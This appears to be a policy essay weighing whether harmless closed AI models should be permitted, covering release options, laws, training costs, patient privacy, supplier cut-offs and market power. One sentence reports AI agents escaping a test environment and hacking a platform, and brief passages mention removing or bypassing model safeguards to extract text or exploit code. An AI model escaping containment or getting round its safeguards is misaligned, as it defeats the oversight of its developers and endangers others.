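# Whether closed AI models should be permitted when they pose no general public risk, and the choice between closed and open release

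## Closed models, open models and the question of permission

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are closed. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France, publish weights for anyone to download. The choice matters outside the industry because it determines who can examine a powerful system and who can switch it off. Part of the dispute is whether a developer should be free to keep a model closed when it does not threaten the public at large, which looks like the easy case.

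### From in-house use to full openness

A model's weights are stored as a file. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, the file holds hundreds of billions of values and can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, estimates that leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars to produce such a file. Copying it costs almost nothing, so it matters a great deal who gets a copy.

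*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, the developer uses the model only in-house. It can monitor every use, retrain or delete the model, and keep the model's existence secret. Outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. The paper warns that developers can cherry-pick the samples they publish from such systems. For example, pictures of animals and human silhouettes reveal little about how a model depicts people. Keeping a model in-house also doesn't guarantee that it stays isolated. CNN's *Open vs. closed* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment during an experiment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and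 datasets.

A developer may then admit selected partners, such as auditors, researchers or a few customers. Partners can test the model more closely than the public can, and as long as it stays on the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do and end their access. A government may also decide who gets access. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that OpenAI agreed in 2026 to let the US government approve every customer for its GPT-5.6 model. The developer has less control once partners hold the weights themselves, because it cannot fully monitor whether they pass them on. A staged release can also fail if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through its own servers in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman notes that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

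Most people use AI models through hosted access, where they type into an app or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers return the answer. The developer can record requests, refuse some of them, limit their number and fix a fault for every user at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) calls this arrangement "structured access", in which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. The developer can also withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company found screening its users too complex and took both models offline for everyone.

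Outsiders with hosted access can study a model's inputs and outputs, which can reveal more than one might expect. Solaiman mentions a testing tool that researchers used to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API alone. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), but under the developer's restrictions and on its machines. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the ability to audit such models as often highly constrained. CSET counts both in-house and hosted models as closed because outsiders cannot download the weights of either.

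Publishing the weights ends most of the developer's control. The developer can no longer see who runs the model or for what. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but copies elsewhere survive. The developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Even the July 2026 open letter defending open weights, as published by Microsoft (2026), concedes that released weights are beyond the original developer's control. Users can also remove the safeguards. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, cite "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama with its safeguards removed, and put the cost of removing them at under $200.

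Outsiders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, keep their data there and test the model for as long as they like. But they usually cannot see how the developer made it, because the training data and code may stay private. Nobel and colleagues give the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The cause may be that its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but someone who has only the weights can do little more than guess at this.

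The developer of a fully open model publishes the weights, the training code and either the training data or enough information to rebuild it, as AI2 does with its OLMo models. A fully open model is no easier for its developer to recall than an open-weight one, but it lets outsiders trace a behaviour to its source, retrain the model from scratch or change its basic design. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that open weights let people run a model, while full openness also lets them decide whether to trust it and build the next one.

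A developer loses nearly all its control over a model once others can download it, but outsiders learn how the model was made only at the most open end of the scale. A single scale from closed to open also hides some differences between models. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Unbundling AI Openness* that a model can combine open weights with closed data, or thorough documentation with restricted use. A law that required "openness" would therefore have to specify which kinds it meant.

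### Who would have to ask permission

A rule that permits closed models only when they are harmless presupposes that a developer otherwise needs permission to keep a model closed. The law generally makes the opposite assumption about software. Nobel and colleagues explain that proprietary control is the default under copyright law, since whoever writes code automatically receives exclusive rights to copy, distribute and modify it. A developer that never releases the model file hardly needs even that protection. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025), treats the choice between open and closed release as "fundamentally up to the developer". Critics also describe the choice as the developer's. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel complain that the decision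 to release weights rests solely on developers' judgment, with no shared standards to guide it.

The broadest check on whether any jurisdiction requires developers to publish model weights is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It compares nine frameworks for the most capable models as they stood in June 2026: six US state bills, some of them now law; the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice; the commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024; and a proposal by Anthropic. None of the measures it describes requires developers to publish weights, and nearly all the frameworks require them to protect weights against unauthorised access. The comparison shows that the best-known AI safety regimes are written on the assumption that developers may keep models closed. It does not cover China, India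 or most other countries, so it cannot rule out a duty to publish weights elsewhere.

The rule would make it unlawful for a developer to keep a dangerous model secret and so beyond public scrutiny. Without it, a developer's staff could find that a model can help a novice build a weapon, and nobody else would know. Nobel and colleagues write that outside experts cannot independently verify the safety of a closed model and must trust the company's word. Landay adds that closed systems can suffer breaches, misuse or failures that outsiders cannot detect.

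Taken literally, though, the rule would require the developer of a dangerous model to publish it, permanently giving the dangerous capability to everyone who wanted it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies some protection from antitrust law in exchange for publishing capable models that have first passed independent risk evaluations. Models that failed would stay closed, the opposite of what the rule requires. Inspection is a better answer to the worry about secret dangers, for instance through tests by outsiders or disclosure to a regulator, neither of which requires the developer to publish the model. A more sensible version of the rule would exempt harmless closed models from inspection and require it for dangerous ones.

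### Two kinds of exemption

That revision changes what "exemption" means, and a good deal of confusion comes from using one word for two things.

An openness exemption is permission to keep a model closed under a rule that would otherwise require its developer to open it. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring open weights for every model that a company offers to the public. The proposal includes an openness exemption for internal and research models, so a company could keep a model closed if it used the model only in-house.

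A safety exemption releases a developer from testing, disclosure or reporting duties because its model falls below a stated level of risk. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, the American bill H.R. 8094 would impose disclosure duties on a developer whose model poses significant risks to security, civil rights or public health, has more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train. A developer whose model met none of these criteria would not have to disclose anything under the bill. Developers could keep their models' weights private whether or not the disclosure duties applied to them.

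A developer can be exempt from having to release a model openly without being exempt from safety duties, and vice versa. Gold's carve-out would let a company keep an in-house model closed but would not excuse it from any separate duty to test that model. H.R. 8094 exempts fully open models from disclosure whatever their risk, and the White House's voluntary review of 2026 reportedly leaves out open models too. A developer can therefore sometimes avoid safety duties just by releasing a model openly.

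### What counts as a general public risk

Both kinds of exemption need a test of harmlessness. General public risk here means a material chance of serious harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customers and who did not agree to accept that risk. Judging it depends on how severe the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether they consented.

Legislators disagree most about severity. CSIS finds that current US state bills define catastrophe by 50 or 100 deaths and by $1 billion in damage. The European Union counts the death of, or serious harm to, a single person as a serious incident, along with violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill with thresholds close to those in the state bills. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that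 imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, provided the threat came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control.

Three hypothetical cases show what the definition covers. In the first, a model can design a pathogen. The harm would be extreme and could reach millions of people who never agreed to the risk. Every framework in the CSIS comparison that lists risks would cover this one.

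Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applications and marks down applicants from one ethnic group. The applicants are outsiders to the sale, and signing an application form is hardly consent to a biased score they cannot see. A family may lose a house, though nobody dies, and one model can score a whole region. This falls within general public risk if the losses are serious and there is a material chance of them. Anthropic's draft would not cover the case, because the harm comes from none of the three listed causes. The European list includes violations of fundamental rights, and discrimination in lending is plausibly one. (The frameworks that CSIS compares concern large general-purpose models, so a bank's purpose-built software might fall outside them anyway.) Whoever drafts an exemption for harmless models therefore has to choose which list to use, and the American one would exempt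 a great many harmful models.

The last case is a writing assistant that produces bad prose and wastes its subscribers' money. The subscribers chose it and can cancel, and ordinary contract and consumer protection law deals with the rest. This is not a general public risk, however many subscribers there are. But that reasoning applies only when the buyer is also the person harmed. If a hospital buys a poor diagnostic model, its patients bear the harm.

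It is also difficult to decide what the chance of harm should be measured against. A model may be able to do something alarming that a search engine, or a model already free to download, can do just as well. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. It is a fair measure of a single release but can mislead when applied to a series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

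The definition of general public risk excludes market power and dependence. It therefore excludes Landay's main complaint about closed models, which is that a handful of companies decide who gets access and at what price, while customers build up a history with the product that makes it hard to leave. These grievances are real, and they affect people who never chose the product. But if they counted as public risk, almost any successful closed model would be a public danger, and there would be no harmless case left to discuss. It is clearer to ask about safety first and then see how much of the objection to closed models remains.

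### Three positions

The first position is to permit closed models by default. Under it, developers choose how to release their models and need not justify keeping them closed. The AI Action Plan takes this view, while also asking the federal government to create a supportive environment for open models. In *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that neither form is inherently better and that government should not favour one. Cato makes this argument to defend open models against restriction, but it applies equally to closed ones.

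Others would judge a model by its capability, whatever the form of release. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, bases the power to block a model on the harm the model could do. On this view, a developer may keep a harmless model closed or release it openly, but has duties for a dangerous model in either case. The debate is then about where to set the threshold for a safety exemption and who measures whether a model is below it.

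Only the third position would bar companies from keeping a harmless model closed. Gold, an engineer writing on his own blog, would require open weights for any model a company offers to the public, regardless of risk. He wants to slow the leading developers, and he distrusts every finer-grained rule. He argues that companies help write the rules that regulate them, such as compute thresholds and embedded evaluators, and that these rules then grow more complex until only those companies can afford to comply. A flat duty to publish, in his view, would leave them no loopholes. The drawback is that the duty would apply equally to a harmless spelling tutor and a model capable of designing a pathogen.

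## The case for permitting closed models that do the public no harm

The arguments for permitting harmless closed models support exempting developers from publishing them, but not from testing them or reporting the results. Some of these arguments only place the burden of proof on whoever wants to compel publication, who can meet it by showing a serious harm of another kind, such as a few suppliers dominating a market. Others would still weigh against compelled publication even then.

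### The harm principle

The argument from liberty goes back to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against their will only "to prevent harm to others". For closed models it runs:

- The government may compel someone to act only to prevent harm to other people.
- A duty to publish weights compels a developer to act.
- The model in question harms nobody else.
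- So the government may not impose the duty on that developer.

The conclusion follows, but the claim that the model harms nobody else is harder to establish than it looks. A model can pose no general public risk and still leave some outsiders worse off, for instance by driving a competitor out of business. Mill accepted some losses of this kind. He argued that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's disappointment, and that society should protect the losers only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force. By that standard, a customer whom the developer misled about the model has grounds for complaint, but a firm that merely loses business to a better closed model does not.

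Mill also placed a more relevant limit on the liberty principle. "Trade is a social act", he wrote, because selling goods to the public affects other people's interests and so comes within society's jurisdiction. He defended free trade separately, on the ground that it gives buyers cheap and good products. A company that sells hosted access therefore can't rely on the liberty principle alone, and needs evidence that permitting closed models has good results for the public. A developer that uses its model only in-house has a better claim under the principle, and even Gold's proposal doesn't cover internal models.

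Mill also accepted some laws that force people to act, such as those compelling witnesses to give evidence in court. Requiring a company to show its model to a regulator in confidence is fairly similar, but requiring it to publish the weights goes much further. Mill was writing about individuals, however. A company owes its existence and its owners' limited liability to the law, so a legislature has more room to attach conditions to its business than to a hobbyist's experiments at home.

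These arguments support a presumption in favour of permitting closed models. The presumption is worth having because it requires a government to give a reason before it forces anyone to publish a model. Proof of serious economic harm could be enough, even if the model poses no danger to life.

### Right-to-compute laws

In April 2025, Montana became the first state to write a presumption of this kind into law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), state and local restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include software, algorithms and machine learning, and therefore AI models. The government must show that a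 restriction serves an interest of the highest order in protecting the public and that nothing less restrictive would do. American courts apply a similar test, known as strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights.

The act's examples of a compelling interest are stopping fraud and deception, protecting people from deepfakes, dealing with nuisances from data centres, and ensuring that AI-controlled critical infrastructure has a risk management policy. The list is open-ended but does not mention market power.

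Supporters value the test mainly because it takes the burden of proof off innovators. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, says in Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* that they become "innocent until proven guilty".

It is less clear whether the act would defeat a duty to publish weights. After publication, the developer could still own the model and run it. It would have to argue that being forced to give everyone a copy restricts its ownership, because a model file's value comes mostly from the power to exclude others. The state could reply that the act protects only lawful purposes, and that selling access to a closed model would no longer be lawful. But that reply would exempt any new prohibition from the act's test, so a court might well reject it. The act also refers to citizens' rights, though the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational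 Liberty in America* reads the guarantee as covering organisations too. The act does not override federal law, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it.

The test would protect someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home as readily as a company that keeps its weights private. It does not distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones. A Montana agency that restricted the use of a model until its developer had tested it would have to meet the same standard, so the act is also relevant to safety exemptions.

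Advocates have described the act as stricter on safety than it is. According to the Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (2026), Montana requires companies to build in a shutdown mechanism and review their risks annually. The enacted text contains neither duty. It requires an organisation that uses AI to control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy, which it may do after deploying the system.

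Other states have mostly not followed Montana. Many of their bills draw on the *Right to Compute Act*, a template from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). In late April 2026, LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026) counted five right-to-compute proposals, two in New Hampshire and one each in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. New Hampshire's proposed constitutional amendment had already failed. Its ordinary bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) praises Montana's measure and a narrower one that Idaho lawmakers had considered, which was aimed only at AI regulation.

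Ohio's bill would suit AI developers better than Montana's law. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* covers the "use, development, deployment, or possession" of a computational resource, so a developer would not have to rely on a broad reading of ownership. But it would bind only local governments and state agencies, so the legislature could still require publication by statute. The bill had cleared committee by August 2026, but the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392* page showed no vote by the full House. Montana appears to be the only state with such a law in force.

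Critics cited in Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* warn that large corporations could benefit most from these laws. In Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), the critic Zellers argues that big technology companies want to keep their services available everywhere without dealing with each local government. Zellers may be right about their motives, but that doesn't settle whether the test is a good one.

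Eric Gastfriend, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raised a more serious difficulty when he told Pluribus News that policymakers should not repeat their mistake with social media, where they acted too late or not at all. Requiring proof of harm before acting works badly when evidence is slow to emerge, and it works worse for closed models because the developer holds much of the evidence. It is therefore reasonable to presume that a closed model is harmless only if someone other than the developer can discover when it isn't. This is a strong reason to allow outside inspection of closed models, but only a weak reason to force developers to publish them.

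### Recovering the cost of training

The investment argument depends on copying a model being much cheaper than training one. Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas anyone with the weights can run the model for the price of the computing. If the law required developers to publish their weights, a rival could download a model and undercut the company that paid to train it. Developers would expect this and invest less. The public would then get fewer or worse models, and forcing the release of harmless models would not make it any safer.

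In *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025), DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, put the cost of one day's use of the processors that served two of its models at $87,072. Had it charged its full R1 price for all the text they handled, its revenue would have been $562,027, nearly six and a half times the computing cost. A developer would use the difference to pay back its training costs, but a rival with the same weights and equally efficient machines could charge half as much and still make money.

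The same figures also provide evidence against the argument. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, which the company could recover in 12 days at that theoretical margin. Actual recovery would take longer, because the training figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek warned that its real revenue was substantially lower, partly because it gives its app away. A model that cost $300 million would need about 21 months to recover that at the same margin, and a better model would probably have replaced it by then.

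The omitted research costs are large. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Around $5 billion of this went on research and training, and the rest on serving users. CNBC reported in September 2024 that OpenAI expected revenue of about $3.7 billion that year. So even with its main models closed, the company was relying on investors who hoped for profits later, and a duty to publish would have given them less reason to expect those profits.

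Some companies release their models' weights and still earn money, often from something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Meta funded its Llama models with advertising revenue. Mistral sells services to businesses, and in 2025 it kept the weights of one commercial model, Mistral Medium 3, private. These examples show that open release can make commercial sense for a company with other income, but they are weak evidence of what would happen to a company that had to publish everything it sold.

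The investment argument justifies keeping a model closed only until the developer has had a fair chance to recover its costs. Patents follow the same principle, giving an inventor exclusive rights for a fixed period in return for disclosing the invention. A law requiring developers to publish a model two or three years after launch might preserve much of the incentive to invest. The argument is also weak where taxpayers funded the training.

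Gold wants to slow the leading developers, partly by reducing their investment. Anyone who shares that aim will see the investment argument as a reason for forced publication. For everyone else, it supports a presumption against forced publication, which evidence could outweigh, for example if a developer had long since recovered its costs and was using its position to keep prices high.

### Patient records and other confidential data

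Language models can memorise and reproduce passages of their training text. Publishing a model's weights may therefore make some of that text public.

Suppose a group of hospitals trains a model on the notes of two million patients so that it can draft discharge letters. The model works well, and only the hospitals' staff use it. Then a law requires the hospitals to publish the weights. A stranger could download the file, type the opening of a letter with a patient's name and date of birth, and generate thousands of continuations until one matched a real record. Staff could notice and block such attempts on the hospitals' servers, but nobody could do so on the stranger's computer, and the hospitals could not get the file back. The patients neither built nor bought the model, and they gave their details to get treatment. If the extraction worked, the duty to publish would have turned a harmless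 model into a general public risk.

In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how likely several downloadable models were to reproduce memorised text. They gave each model a short passage from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens (words or parts of words). For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, that probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel.

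Repetition most likely explains the gap, because passages from Harry Potter appear all over the internet. Most patient records, like the obscure novel, are rarely repeated, so the danger is smaller than the Harry Potter figure suggests. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman and colleagues (2021) tried to recover patients' conditions from a model trained on hospital records, and their simple methods mostly failed. They cautioned that more sophisticated attacks might succeed, and their model was tiny by current standards. The hospitals also have to worry about rare cases, because a patient with a long illness may appear in the data many times, as doctors often copy details from one note to the next.

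Keeping a model closed does not by itself stop its training data from leaking. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models. After bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they got it to produce nearly 96% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%. The privacy of a hosted model therefore depends on its developer's filters. The hospitals' model is safer than either of these because outsiders cannot send it prompts.

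Developers can also reduce the problem at its source with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the finished model. Google used it to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model it released in 2025, and detected no memorised training text. But Google judged VaultGemma roughly as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. A hospital could accept that loss for some tasks, but probably not all.

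The privacy argument covers fewer models than the other arguments do. It applies to models trained on medical files, bank records or legal correspondence, but hardly at all to models trained on public web pages. Where it applies, it is hard to defeat by showing that keeping the model closed causes other harms. Even if the hospitals' model gave them an unfair advantage over a smaller clinic, publishing it would still expose the patients' information.

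### When a narrower remedy would do

A health regulator worried about the hospitals' model could test it on the hospitals' own machines without moving the weights. Many legal systems have a principle for such cases, called proportionality. A measure that burdens someone's rights must pursue a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it, go no further than necessary, and have benefits that justify the burden. Montana's law includes the necessity part of this test, since an interest counts as compelling only if the state "cannot" achieve it "through less restrictive means".

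Secrecy about a model troubles people mostly because they have to take the developer's word for what it does. An audit or a disclosure rule lets someone check, and either is less of a burden than publishing the model. Where one of them would address the concern, a ban on closed models is excessive.

The lending model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group does harm the public, but a regulator could address that harm without requiring the bank to publish the weights. The regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's ethnicity, and compare the scores. If the scores showed bias, it could order the bank to correct the model or stop using it. Requiring publication would be even harder to justify for a model that does the public no harm.

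The proportionality argument fails where the narrower remedy would not address the concern. An audit would not help a business that fears its supplier will shut down a model it relies on, but the law could require a notice period, or require the developer to deposit the weights with a third party that would release them if the service ended. A researcher who wants to change a model's inner workings needs the weights, but the developer could let approved researchers work with them on secured machines before anyone considered a public release. No audit would satisfy someone who wants every company to be able to build on every commercial model, or who wants to make AI development less profitable. The disagreement with Gold is therefore about whether his aim justifies the burden, and pointing to a less restrictive rule does not by itself settle that.

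Even when closed models are proven to do other harm, the remedy should be proportionate. If a developer has locked its customers in, a regulator should first consider requiring it to let them transfer their data and settings to a competitor. If weaker measures fail, the regulator could still force the developer to publish the model, as far as constitutional and trade-secret law allows.

### Users with different needs

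Neither closed nor open release suits every user, as the Cato Institute argues. An accountancy firm with no technical staff may want a service that another company runs and updates. A newspaper that must protect its sources may prefer a model on its own computers. A linguist studying how a model learned grammar needs both the model and its training data. A law that permits only one form of release would therefore leave some users worse off.

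But a duty to publish weights would not end hosted access. The accountancy firm could keep using the same model on the developer's servers or a cheaper rival's. It might lose access to any model that the developer would not have built, or would not have offered to outsiders, if required to publish the weights. The argument from variety therefore depends heavily on the arguments about investment and confidential data. A separate point in its favour is that some customers value a supplier's ability to fix or withdraw a model everywhere at once.

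If a few closed services became so dominant that developers stopped releasing good open-weight models, the newspaper and the linguist would have little left to choose from, and the same concern for variety would give a government reason to intervene. So this argument, too, creates only a presumption that holds as long as users can get both forms, as they can now.

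## Objections to closed models that remain even when they are safe

Outsiders can have good reason to object to a closed model even when it poses no general public risk. Its supplier can withdraw it, overcharge for it or hide how it works, and a few suppliers may gain political influence that nobody voted to give them. These are objections to exempting safe closed models from a requirement to be open, and a developer could not answer them by passing every safety test. Publishing the weights would address some of them fairly well but would hardly help with others.

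### Dependence on a supplier that can end access

A business that builds its software around a hosted model has no copy of its own. The supplier can raise the price, retire the version or switch it off, and a government with authority over the supplier can order the supplier to do so.

The clearest example began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, a letter from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day,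 explained that the ban covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The government's reasons were unclear. A Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026) says the letter cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters also saw the letter and reported, in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that officials feared such use by China, Russia or other countries. By Anthropic's account, the immediate trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities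 and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same. The company had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it.

The order's legal basis was also in doubt. It relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert Reuters consulted. Other specialists questioned whether the power covered hosted models, since customers use them remotely and the regulations do not control remote access. S&P Global (2026) reported that a senior Commerce official later told Congress the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

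On June 26 the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at about 100. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The public had used it for three days before losing access for 19. During that time Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

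The government acted on security grounds, so Fable 5 is an imperfect example of a harmless model, but most of the people who lost access were under no suspicion. A supplier can also cut off a customer for reasons unrelated to public safety. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and sets a cut-off date of November 12, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed (76 days). Developers who relied on Cursor were not party to the dispute. OpenAI extended the deadline and then dropped the plan in December under a new agreement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

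Some observers think the June episode caused more alarm than it deserved. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) describes the order as a hasty reaction with the only tool the administration had, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies would have less self-destructive ways to do it. But he also reports that the European Union's most senior digital official asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get it. Customers seem fairly relaxed, as researchers and analysts quoted in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* say that most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence, although more are open to mixing suppliers.

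European researchers disagree about the remedy in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could compete, and would instead secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

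Publishing the weights would protect well against this problem. Nobody could have switched off a copy of Fable 5 that a customer had already downloaded. The customer would still need costly machines to run it, probably with American chips, and would get later versions only if the developer kept publishing them. For most businesses, a second supplier is the cheaper protection. Software that could switch to another model would have lost some quality in June but kept working.

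Legal protections short of publication work better against suppliers than against governments. A notice period gave Cursor's users 76 days, but it would not have helped against a government order that took effect the day it arrived. Depositing the weights with a third party would protect users from a government only if the third party were outside its reach, and that government might well forbid the developer to send the weights there. Compulsory publication is therefore easiest to defend for a service that people cannot replace and cannot go three weeks without, and few models currently fit that description.

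### Market power

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) separates openness from price. In its model of the industry, a business earns θ from each unit of use and pays the developer a fee of *w*, so it keeps θ − *w*. Openness affects what the business spends on adapting the AI model to its own work. A developer that sells its closed model directly to customers controls both the fee and the adaptation cost, because it sets the price and decides what customers may change. Publishing the weights immediately makes adaptation cheaper, but it lowers the fee only if the licence lets other companies host the model and they compete on price.

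Closed models cost more, but the best of them perform better. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compared models' error rates on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with the cost of running the test. Open-weight models gave the best results for the money at low and middle prices, while closed models accounted for most of the lowest error rates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source, put the overall performance gap at 3% in its first *State of Open Source AI* report in 2026, but the gap was much wider on long, multi-step tasks. Carey, in *Mozilla Report*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the most demanding test of that kind in the report, against 67.9% for the best open model.

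Mozilla reports that open models account for roughly a third of usage but only 4% of revenue. If both figures are right, closed models earn about 12 times as much as open ones for each unit of use. The first figure is uncertain, however. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same report but gives the share as 20%, which would cut the ratio to six. Business Standard (2026) traces the one-third figure to OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many different models, and dates it to late 2025. That figure was soon out of date, since Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models alone had passed half of the marketplace's usage by the summer of 2026. Mozilla's announcement does not explain how the 4% figure was calculated.

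A revenue gap of this size could mean that closed developers are exploiting customers who cannot leave, or that customers are paying for something better. *State of AI* (2026), which studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, offers some evidence for each explanation. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly $2 per million tokens and had around 9,000 times the usage of small open models that cost a few cents. Sellers can charge a great deal when customers hardly respond to price. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones were mostly more capable. It did not measure how customers respond when the price of a model they already use rises.

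Falling prices and customers' ability to switch count against the darker reading. Mozilla found that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in the three years to 2026, and it gives open models much of the credit. The rapid growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter also shows that many customers can switch. But OpenRouter is a marketplace designed to make switching easy, and a bank with a three-year contract and a thousand trained staff may find it much harder. Mozilla's survey of developers points to another reason closed models keep their lead. While 79% of respondents used open models, only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. SlashData, which ran the survey, attributed much of this gap to a lack of tools and support, which publishing more weights would not provide.

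*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that longer-term bond yields tended to rise in the days around open model launches and fall around closed ones. The paper used yields because, in theory, long-term interest rates reflect what investors expect of the economy. The difference is hard to interpret because, for bonds of five years and longer, it was already statistically significant 12 days before launch, and four days later it was no longer significant at the usual 5% level at any maturity. Investors may have anticipated the launches, or the pattern may be partly noise. The study measures investors' expectations, so it can't show whether developers of closed models overcharge anyone.

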